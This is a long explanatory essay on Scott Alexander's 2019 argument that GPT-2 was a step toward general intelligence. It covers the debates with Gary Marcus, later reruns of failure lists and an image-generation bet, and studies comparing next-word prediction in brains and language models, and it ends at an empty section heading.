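# Scott Alexander's "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" (2019) and How to Reason from Scaling Evidence

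## What GPT-2 could do and what Alexander argued

"GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" is an essay that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 19 February 2019. It is about GPT-2, a program that the research laboratory OpenAI had announced the week before and had trained only to guess the next word of a text. Alexander argued that GPT-2 was doing a weaker version of what human minds do, and that this made it a step toward general intelligence, a system's ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the opposite view, and the two were still arguing about GPT-2's successors years later, with bets and forecasts along the way.

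The essay is an early example of looking at a system that does many things badly and predicting from it what a bigger system of the same kind will do. People have made this inference many times since.

### Predicting the next word

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. Take a fragment that Alexander himself used, "I have a little ___". The model gives every word it knows a probability. Suppose it puts 0.20 on "sister", 0.15 on "problem" and next to nothing on "asymptote" (the numbers are invented). The real text continues with "sister". The training procedure then charges the model a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word, here −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, and nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so that "sister" would have come out a little likelier. At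 0.25 the penalty would be 1.39. The procedure repeats this across the whole training text. In symbols, the model's probability for a text of n pieces is the product

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and training pushes down the sum of the negative logarithms of those factors. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts again.

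Filling in "sister" takes little knowledge, but some blanks require more. In "The bakery sold 12 loaves before noon and 9 after, so that day it sold ___", a model that can add will get a smaller penalty than one that has only learned that numbers follow the word "sold". Being able to add reduces the penalty whenever sums appear in the text, so a network could learn addition without anyone asking for it. Whether a given network does has to be checked.

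OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It built the model in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and described the result as a direct scale-up of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. It initially withheld the largest version, citing concerns about malicious use, and released a much smaller one. Outsiders in February 2019 were therefore mostly judging GPT-2 by samples OpenAI had picked or by the weaker, smaller model.

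GPT-2 was very good at predicting the next word. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, OpenAI's *Better language models* lists a perplexity of 17.48 against a previous record of 18.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty, so 17.48 is about the uncertainty of choosing among 17 or 18 equally likely words at each step. GPT-2 also set records on Winograd Schema, a test of which noun a pronoun stands for. Unlike most of the other language models in these comparisons, it had not trained on the kind of text being tested.

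### The scores on tasks nobody trained it for

A different set of results caught Alexander's attention. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), the OpenAI team behind GPT-2, tested it zero-shot, meaning with no training examples made for the task. They turned each task into a text for GPT-2 to continue. For reading comprehension, they supplied a passage, a conversation about it, and then "A:". For summaries, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. For translation, they wrote a few pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence" and left the last pair unfinished. Those pairs are examples of a sort, but they were only in the prompt and didn't change the model's parameters.

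| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA, F1) | 55 | Level with or above 3 of 4 baseline systems; humans about 89 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Best system trained without paired translations: 33.5 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Slightly worse than swapping words one by one from a learned dictionary |
| Summarizing news (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0; its first three sentences: 31.6 |
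| Factual questions (exact answers) | 4.1% | Systems that search documents: 30–50% |

All three measures reward overlap with a human answer. F1 counts shared words, while BLEU and ROUGE compare words and short word sequences in translations and summaries. The reading-comprehension score is the most respectable, since the baselines had learned from more than 127,000 training examples and GPT-2 from none. But GPT-2 often relied on tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries scored very poorly on ROUGE, ten points below a program that copies out an article's opening. They also garbled details, such as how many cars had been in a crash. Still, the score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers removed the "TL;DR:" prompt, so the prompt did steer the model toward summarizing.

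GPT-2 could translate French into English, though badly, which is surprising because OpenAI had deliberately filtered out web pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through, about 500 times less than earlier work on translation without paired texts had used. GPT-2 was "untrained" in translation in the sense that no one had trained it specifically for that task. The web pages it learned from still included some French sentences with English versions beside them, just as they included questions with their answers.

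### From dreams to slurry

Alexander first responded on 18 February with a companion post on Slate Star Codex, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*. In it he describes the brain as a machine that builds a model of the world by predicting its own sensations. Neuroscientists call this theory predictive processing, and he grants that it would be an exaggeration to say the brain does nothing else. GPT-2's stories struck him as dreams. In one battle scene with Legolas and Gimli, characters appear and vanish, and the number of Rings shifts between one and two. He tries three explanations. Allan Hobson, Charles Hong and Karl Friston hold that the sleeping brain runs its model without correction from the senses in order to simplify the model; Alexander says he does not understand this argument at all. Some machine-learning acquaintances told him of networks that have to generate made-up data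 as part of learning, which he only half follows. Finally, he suggests that this is what bad prediction machines sound like, whether they are sleeping brains or the best program of 2019. This is the most plausible of the three explanations, but also the weakest claim, because two quite different predictors could both fail first at keeping a story coherent, since that is the hardest part.

The same post also claims that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world", which matters more for the later argument. Alexander's evidence is an essay on the causes of the American Civil War, which GPT-2 wrote after a prompt about a homework assignment. He thinks it shows a rudimentary understanding of the war. The essay does read like homework, as a commenter noticed, so the model had picked up the form the prompt called for. But it is poor evidence that the model understood the history.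 It says Thomas Jefferson declared in 1791 that the Constitution was made only for a moral and religious people, a line John Adams wrote in 1798. A model that had learned only which names and phrases appear together would make that mistake.

A machine-learning researcher, whom Alexander does not name, replied to him that GPT-2 was still "a brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blends up the internet and gives back an unappetizing slurry of it. Alexander answered in his essay of 19 February. In the opening, preserved in a reading the SSC Podcast (2019) released two days later, he resists saying the same of "your mom," then adds that he thinks it would have been true.

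He argues for this by describing a series of increasingly careful plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the second changes a few words, and the third rebuilds the sentence. The last keeps only the concept and puts it in new words, which people no longer call plagiarism. On this account, GPT-2 reads many fantasy battles, distils them to the concept of a fantasy battle and builds a new one from it. In Alexander's view, people do the same with everything they have lived through and read, and "the difference is how finely we blend it."

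One objection is that people sometimes have original ideas. Alexander answers that most fantasy novels copy Tolkien, and that Tolkien himself blended history, experience and older literature so thoroughly that he created a new genre. Scientists find patterns in nature that nobody had noticed, so Einstein too was a very good recognizer of patterns. A program also has to recognize a pattern before it can copy it, so calling it "just a pattern matcher" is less damning than it sounds.

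The plagiarist series is a good argument against a sharp line between copying and understanding. It does less to show where GPT-2 falls between them. The last plagiarist, unlike the others, has grasped the concept, and the researcher doubted that GPT-2 had grasped any concepts. A smooth series of cases from copying to understanding also doesn't show whether one method of learning can progress all the way from one to the other.

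Alexander then turns to the deeper understanding that people supposedly have and programs lack. He notes that GPT-2 could count from one to five, match a phrase to its acronym, and write poetry of a sort. Nobody taught it these abilities, which came from learning to predict words. He argues that reason and the rest of human understanding are abilities too: "AIs don't have them yet. But they can learn." Here the essay moves from a remark about people to a claim about the future of machines.

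Alexander takes the argument further with a thought experiment about P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. He imagines a text predictor with nearly unlimited computing power and training data that include a great many proofs. To predict the next step of any proof as well as possible, it would probably develop an internal model of mathematics or of mathematicians' minds. Given the prompt "P ≠ NP", it would generate a proof by prediction, just as GPT-2 generates a battle with orcs. Alexander says that such a system would still be a pattern matcher, and that its proof would only show that intelligence is pattern matching at a sufficiently abstract level.

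The thought experiment depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is nearly unlimited resources, which removes the hard question of how much skill a program of realistic size gets from a realistic amount of text. The second is that a program that predicts human writing would produce a correct proof, when it would actually produce what people would be likely to write. In 2019, people usually followed "P ≠ NP" with a remark that the problem was open or with a flawed proof. Alexander addresses this by letting the system train on proofs and continue them, but it would then need a way to tell good proofs from bad ones, which the thought experiment does not provide.

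### Three claims in one

Alexander makes three claims without separating them, though each could be true or false independently of the others: a program can learn many skills from prediction, people learn in the same way, and more of the same training will make programs more capable.

The claim that prediction can teach skills was already well supported. Low scores do not weaken it much, because it is a claim about what can happen, and even 11.5 points at French translation is a skill that nobody put there on purpose. Alexander soon had more evidence, which went against his own expectations. He had found that the released version of GPT-2 could not manage rhyme and meter, and had concluded that a program that had never heard a sound could not work out rhythm from strings of letters. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen then retrained the small model on 117 megabytes of old English verse,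 and the retrained model could. In Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019), posted on 14 March, Alexander admitted that he had mistaken a shortage of training data for a fundamental limit. By January 2020 a version of GPT-2 was playing chess with him. Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes how it played by predicting strings such as "e2e4", though nobody had given it any notion of a board, and took his rook. Alexander summed up his 2019 essay there as the view that GPT-2 was a general pattern recognizer with text as its input and output, so it could be applied to any problem that can be turned into text. But the poetry and the chess both came from extra training on a chosen subject. They show that the network could learn many things by prediction, which is a weaker result than learning them all from one pass over the web.

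The essay supports its claim that people learn the same way with the examples of Tolkien, Einstein and the plagiarists. These examples compare only what people and GPT-2 produce. In February 2019 hardly anyone had studied how GPT-2 produced a sentence internally, and the companion post's account of the brain was one of several theories. The claim about people also gives little support to the other two claims. Just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings, text prediction might produce a program that reasons even if children learn quite differently.

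A forecaster would care most about the claim about further training, but the essay is vague on it. Alexander says that GPT-2 is worse than a person because it is less powerful than a brain, which suggests that more power would close the gap. OpenAI's paper gave firmer evidence. Radford and colleagues found that performance across tasks improved log-linearly with model size, meaning that multiplying the number of parameters by some factor added a roughly constant number of points. This was encouraging, but large gains would require much larger models. If each tenfold increase added ten points, going from 55 to 85 on reading comprehension would take a model a thousand times larger. OpenAI only hypothesized further gains from more computation and data. It had tested four models, the largest about thirteen times the size of the smallest, which was not enough to show how far the trend would continue.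 GPT-3 and the first widely used scaling laws, formulas relating a model's error to its size and data, came in 2020.

Alexander gave no date by which the next faculties should appear, no probability that they would, and no result that would have changed his mind. The proof of P ≠ NP comes closest to a test, but it needs resources that nobody will have, and he says in advance that it would not show the system to be anything other than a pattern matcher. He closes by saying that he is trying to play down humans, not play up GPT-2. If we take him at his word, he was making a philosophical point about people, and it would be unfair to grade it as a forecast. But the title calls GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence, and a reader in 2019 could reasonably have asked what a failed step would look like. A fair answer would have been a model ten times larger that translated no better.

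### The reception in 2019

Some readers took the argument to be stronger than it was. Interweave Consulting's *GPT-2* (2019), a blog post of 10 March, attributes to Alexander the thesis that all intelligence is predictive modelling, and that general intelligence is therefore a linear extrapolation of GPT-2. Alexander had disclaimed the first half of that thesis in the companion post. Interweave's own two objections are more interesting. The first is that the brain has many specialized modules, and deep learning would probably move toward something similar, with a separate network design for each kind of work. The second is that writing text that intervenes in human affairs requires being a social actor with interests, which GPT-2 was not. The first objection makes a prediction that counts against the idea that one simple network could keep picking up new faculties. The second is about whether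 a program has interests, and a program could be very capable without having any.

On LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, the post *Implications of GPT-2* went further than Alexander had. Its writer proposed having a later model produce one side of a Turing test, a conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human. If the model passed, the writer suggested, it could imitate a whole hierarchy of AI safety researchers who consult one another and work on the safety problem. A commenter doubted that GPT-2 was any advance toward the strong versions of that test. They disagreed because the writer focused on how much better GPT-2's samples were than anything before them, and the commenter on how far they still fell short.

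The dispute over the word "just" lasted longer. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a later essay on large language models, discusses the "your mom" retort and points out that people mean different things when they call a system just a pattern matcher. Some mean that it memorizes, others that it can't handle anything unlike its training data, and others that it does nothing sophisticated internally. Alexander's retort works against a critic who only means that GPT-2 is made of statistics, since brains may be too. It doesn't answer the other complaints, which one can test by giving the program a question it has not seen and checking the answer. Marcus did this in January 2020 in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which mentions the podcast version of Alexander's essay as one sign of GPT-2's fame.

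## What lists of failures showed

Marcus's January 2020 essay in The Gradient treated GPT-2 as a test of how much of the mind's structure is innate. Nativists, including Kant, Noam Chomsky and Marcus, hold that people are born with a good deal of mental structure, such as a grammar or a grasp of what an object is. Empiricists follow John Locke in thinking that experience supplies nearly all of it. GPT-2 was about as close to Locke's blank slate as anyone could build. OpenAI gave it a general-purpose network and a great deal of text, but no grammar, no categories of noun and verb, and no notion of space, time or cause. If it had learned to understand language, that would have been evidence against nativism.

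Marcus began with what GPT-2 did well. Its sentences were nearly always grammatical, and it stayed on topic and handled typos. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". Then he listed its failures. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It completed a prompt about someone who leaves their keys in a pub and goes home by placing the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives there, it wrote that Peter hadn't known Susan was a ghost. Its answers also varied wildly from one try to the next. It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark Marcus had presented the month before.

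Marcus thought these errors had a common cause. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus answered that people understand many sentences they would not have predicted. A reader of the trophy sentence works out what has happened on the table, whereas GPT-2 had only learned that a number should come next. He concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had "so far" failed, and that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches".

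The list was strong evidence that nobody should rely on GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about what learning from text could achieve, because it described one model at one size. Marcus compared GPT-2 with the tiny language networks of the 1990s but not with smaller versions of GPT-2, although OpenAI had already reported that larger versions did better. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), drawing on cognitive science, distinguishes competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (the output on a particular occasion). A model that can't answer a test in the required format may still assign higher probability to the right answer than to wrong ones. GPT-2 was continuing web text, where "the total number is" isn't always followed by a sum. Still, the format probably doesn't explain why its answer of 24 cookies included "5 as a topping and 2 as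 the filling".

### The reruns of 2022

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. That August, Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis published a new list in MIT Technology Review, this time of GPT-3's failures. GPT-3 continued a story about someone who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice by having the person drink it and die. In another story, it had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

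Alexander gave a selection of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and published the answers in June 2022 in *My Bet*. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, he judged that the newer model got between five and seven right. It counted three trophies and four cookies. It wrongly answered that the lost keys were in the speaker's purse and that a broken bottle still held a third of a litre of water after all the water had come out. One doubtful case was its answer that a native of Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave the newer model credit for 4.5. The half point was for its answer about the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but knew that a court would object.

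Alexander used Marcus's exact wording for these scores and tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had patched the famous ones. But he also reworded some of the prompts that went badly. The prompt about the keys took two attempts, the second in question-and-answer form, before the model answered that they were in the bar. He may well be right that the original wording was poor, since people who say where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved. But anyone who rewords only the failures will find more successes, however capable the model is.

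Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, and passed on a sharper criticism from Davis. Alexander had tested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that had got worse. Testing only failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model gets every question right half the time, at random. If it is asked six of its failed questions again, it will get about three right. The problem is small for GPT-2. If its 20.6% is any guide, it would have got about two of the nine prompts right by luck, so five to seven was a real gain. The 4.5 out of six for GPT-3 is much weaker evidence. Davis ran the whole Technology Review set on the newer model and found a far more modest improvement, with some answers getting worse.

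Alexander called the newer version of GPT-3 bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on examples and ratings from people. Such training is called post-training because it comes after the model has been trained to predict the next word. The InstructGPT models that OpenAI described were no larger than GPT-3. So the jump from GPT-2 is decent evidence for scaling, though the models differed in both size and post-training. The 4.5 out of six is mostly evidence for post-training.

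### What Marcus and Pinker still objected to

Marcus granted that the models had become more likely to get any given example right, but he denied that the underlying fault had gone away. He thought they were improving because they had been trained on more word sequences, and that they still had no world model, an internal representation of how things are and behave. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and had told it to think step by step. It answered nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. Marcus added that he and Davis had never had proper access to the model. A stranger had let them run about 150 examples, enough for what he called a pretty good hunch.

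Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned it down because he expected them to succeed. Since both men thought GPT-4 would make mistakes, the bet couldn't test their disagreement. Marcus himself later called it a sucker bet in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* There he promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh. That commits him to much more than another list of failures does, although the condition "simply bigger" lets him discount a success if OpenAI changes anything else.

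The psychologist Steven Pinker supported Marcus in a 2022 letter on Shtetl-Optimized, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He read the lists as tests of the scientific hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does, and said that nobody should expect a single benchmark to settle it. As for engineering, he doubted that every new GPT would avoid its predecessor's errors. Even if it did, he argued, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, a concept he thinks is meaningless. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment, so in his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

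Pinker is right that fixing a list of blunders doesn't measure the distance to any goal, because nobody chose the list as a sample of everything a mind can do. But for the same reason, errors like the 24 cookies can't show that GPT-2 was far from general intelligence, especially if that term has no clear meaning. People can still ask how many kinds of task each new model handles and how well, which is close to what Alexander meant.

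### The image bet

The other half of the 2022 exchange was about OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, which was poor at compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description in the right relations. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it was liable to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor replied that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked "an actual internal world model", and that solving this was probably AI-complete, meaning as hard as building general AI.

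They bet $100. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

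The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of them, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle disagreements.

Three months later, Alexander claimed in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got three of the five pictures right. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he counted a robot in a hat as a farmer. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They passed only the one of the cat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

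| When | Model | Grader | Prompts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | Chen's team | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen's team | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won | 5 of 5 |

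The grading mattered a good deal. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, by a LessWrong reader, gave the model four out of five. Forecasters also expected success too early, though they were right about the direction of progress. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the community put 90% on a model satisfying Chen in 2023, and none did.

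Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (8 July 2025) reports that GPT-4o got all five prompts right on its first try, a result that is hard to dispute. But it couldn't quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a raven with a key on its shoulder, and a newspaper announcing his win. Alexander compared this failure to a person trying to hold a long instruction in mind after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

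The full title of Alexander's 2022 post credits size with solving the problem ("AI Size Solves Flubs"), but the bet didn't test that. Its terms allowed the best model of the day, however it was built, and developers had changed a lot about how they built them. DALL-E 2 squeezed the prompt into a single summary before drawing anything, which makes it easy to lose details such as who is wearing the lipstick. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on much more detailed captions, and GPT-4o draws with the same network that reads the prompt. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size. The bet does count heavily against Vitor's claim that the task was as hard as general AI, since GPT-4o succeeded and plainly wasn't general AI.

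The same uncertainty affects the text models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post, Alexander himself lists learning from human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, in 2024. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (February 2025), Benjamin Todd wrote that the newer reasoning models did much better on Marcus's kind of question because they could check their work, and that they were still language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. So the models that fixed the old failures were both larger and trained in new ways.

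In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the conclusion Alexander drew from it. He argued that success on five prompts isn't mastery of compositionality, and that the prompts could have ended up in the training data because they had been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

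His point about mastery is sound, and Alexander's newspaper-reading fox supports it. The contamination charge is weaker. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of similar difficulty. Marcus had reported one such success himself, a nightclub scene in which a red basketball rests on a scientist's blue frisbee. In the same thread Alexander apologised to Vitor, who had conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms and announced results without consulting him.

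In a comment under the victory post, Marcus described his main point in 2022 differently: more training data alone wouldn't stop models from making things up or reasoning badly. He thought he was still right about that. This is narrower than the claim a reader would take from the 2020 essay. It is also hard to refute, because no leading developer relied on pure scaling after 2022. If post-training fixed the reasoning, Marcus can say that scaling alone did not. But he had expected the missing piece to be something like explicit symbols and stored propositions, and what Todd describes is mostly more training of the same kind of network.

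### How much a failure should move anyone

In 2022 Alexander wrote that Marcus took GPT's failures as proof that its approach was a dead end. Marcus objected that he had only called them evidence, and Alexander changed the wording, as he noted in *Open Thread 228*. Bayes' rule gives a precise way to express how strong that evidence was. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of the observed result under each.

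All the numbers here are invented. Call the hypotheses "improvement continues to human level" and "it stops short", and start from even odds. A small early model would almost certainly fail questions like Marcus's under either hypothesis. Say the probability is 0.95 if improvement continues and 0.98 if it stops short. Then

odds after GPT-2's failures = 1 × 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.97,

which puts the first hypothesis at about 49%. The failures have barely moved it. Now suppose that later models fix most of the list, and that this had a probability of 0.8 if improvement continues and 0.4 if it stops short. Then

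odds after the fixes ≈ 0.97 × 0.8 / 0.4 ≈ 1.94,

or about 66%.

The result depends mostly on the 0.4, the probability of the fixes on Marcus's view. Marcus expected each model to beat the last for a while, so he could say that the fixes were nearly as likely on his view, perhaps 0.7. The "continues" hypothesis then ends at about 53%, and the reruns are very weak evidence for it. It would also be a mistake to count each fixed prompt separately, because one new model fixed them all at once, possibly for a single reason. Doubling the odds for each of five prompts would give 97%. To move the odds much toward his own view, Marcus would have needed a failure that was unlikely under the "continues" hypothesis, such as a simple task on which much larger models did no better.

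### Testing for failures in 2026

By late 2026, developers were looking for failures themselves. On 24 November, Google DeepMind researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy questions. It has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a starting question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models from earlier in the year had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Google added a public contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding other simple tasks that leading models fail, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

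The exam is therefore a list of failures by design, and the newest models get nearly all of it right. The five best of the 18 tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Part of the drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. People wouldn't score 100% on this measure either. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can do, not tasks that people get right every time.

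The consistency figure supports Marcus. He wrote in 2022 that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors but that he would be very surprised if it became reliable, and models several generations later still sometimes get questions wrong that a child could answer. This matters in practice because someone who gives a model a thousand routine jobs cares about the few that go wrong.

But the exam also undercuts his explanation. In 2020 he took wrong answers as a sign that something was missing, but in 2026 the top five models solved every family when they had several tries, so they have the ability and sometimes fail to use it. Visual perception now accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less there than on text. Even text questions written to trick models now work much less well. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, had advertised that ordinary people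 beat every model tested. The human score, 83.7%, came from only nine people, and the claim was later crossed out.

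## Whether people and language models do the same thing

Alexander said GPT-2 was worse than a person because its network was less powerful than a brain. That explanation holds only if the network and the brain operate in roughly the same way, and nobody could tell whether they did from samples of GPT-2's writing. Neuroscientists have since compared brains and networks more directly, by recording both as they process the same sentences.

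### Prediction in the brain

Predictive processing (also called predictive coding), the theory Alexander drew on for his dream post on Slate Star Codex, holds that the brain learns from prediction errors, the mismatches between what it expected to sense and what it sensed. Someone who hears "Better late than" expects "never", so "cheese" would produce a large error. This error is a lot like the penalty used to train GPT-2, except that a brain keeps learning while it listens and GPT-2's parameters stopped changing when training ended.

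Plenty of indirect evidence suggests that people predict upcoming words. People read predictable words faster, and brain activity rises about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected one. But an unexpected word is often also harder to fit into its sentence, so both effects could come from making sense of the word after it appears.

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that the brain predicts a word before hearing it. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded from their brains. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers (an embedding), in which words with similar uses get similar numbers. For each moment before and after a word began, they fitted a regression to estimate the signal at each electrode from these numbers, then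 tested it on words not used in the fitting. The estimates were better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2's guess about the next word was wrong, the signal before the word matched the guess better than the word actually spoken.

The team also asked 50 other people to guess each of the podcast's 5,113 words. They were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they guessed more easily also tended to be easier for GPT-2 to predict (a correlation of 0.79). Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word continuously, though they granted that the internal mechanisms differ.

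But words also carry information about the words before them. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous one was quite likely "Sherlock". A regression given "Holmes" can therefore reproduce the brain's response to "Sherlock", which makes it look as if the brain anticipated "Holmes". In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on the sound of the speech instead of the brain signal. The upcoming word "predicted" the earlier sound too, and did so better when the word was predictable, even though sound can't anticipate anything. The result held after they removed repeated word pairs, as Goldstein's team had done as a safeguard. The finding about wrong guesses may have the same explanation, because GPT-2 based its guesses on the preceding words.

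In *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reanalysed the podcast recordings along with about ten hours of other listening data. If the brain activates "Holmes" before hearing it, the pattern of brain activity that follows the word should also appear before it. The researchers found this pattern early only in a narrow window just before the word began.

A model can also match the brain well for reasons other than a shared task. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, compared 97 ways of representing language with brain scans of five people. The representations that were better at predicting the next word matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.85. But so did those that transferred well to an English-to-German translation system, though the listeners were presumably not translating into German. Antonello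 and Huth suggest that generally useful features of language fit the brain whatever task produced them, though they still consider predictive coding plausible.

The 2026 studies give mixed evidence. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that brain responses follow the main features of a model's representations, not idiosyncratic ones, which makes the match seem less likely to be an accident of flexible statistics. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) confirms the match in Mandarin, English and French, but finds that how surprising each word is does not explain which layers of a model match best. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied much stricter tests, and no model passed. But on the podcast recordings, one listener's brain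 also failed the tests when compared with another's, so a model's failure there is weak evidence that models differ from people.

Prediction probably plays some part in how people understand speech, but researchers don't yet know whether the brain learns language mainly by predicting it, as GPT-2 did.

### Skimmers and a five-year-old

In her 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, the writer Sarah Constantin compared GPT-2 with inattentive people and wrote that it could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot". OpenAI's samples looked normal to her when she skimmed them. When she concentrated, she noticed that the unicorns in a fake news story had one horn and then four, and that in a battle scene the morning mist cleared and day turned to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws.

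This is better evidence about reading than about writing. People who skim may correct a text without noticing, as they do with a doubled "the", but they need some idea of what the text should mean to correct it. Constantin also thought that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not explicit reasoning. On her account, a person who concentrates is doing something GPT-2 could not do at all. Alexander cited her essay in 2022 to support a different view, that enough pattern matching becomes logical reasoning. Reasoning models have since learned to reason explicitly, though not from prediction alone.

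In the same June 2022 reply to Marcus, Alexander reported asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 11 of the fifteen prompts right (73%) and GPT-3 got 9.5 (63%), so one child and one model differed by a question and a half. The prompts were also ones that earlier models had failed, so they were a poor sample of what children find hard.

If a child can get four of the test's fifteen questions wrong and still have a model of the world, wrong answers alone can't prove that GPT-3 had none. But a child and GPT-3 can get the same score for different reasons. A five-year-old may not know what lawyers wear to court, whereas GPT-3 was trained on a great deal of text about lawyers and still wrote that one would wear a bathing suit there.

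Alexander's other evidence came from the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told Uzbek peasants that there were no camels in Germany and then asked whether a particular German city had any. One replied that he had never seen German villages, and that a large city should have camels. Alexander takes such interviews as evidence that people learn logic on top of weaker abilities. The peasants may instead have been refusing to argue from a premise they couldn't check. One peasant, asked about the colour of bears in the far north, said he would believe an old man who had seen a white one there, which is a sensible rule of evidence. Alexander was about 50% confident that his picture of the mind was right.

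### What GPT-2 showed about language

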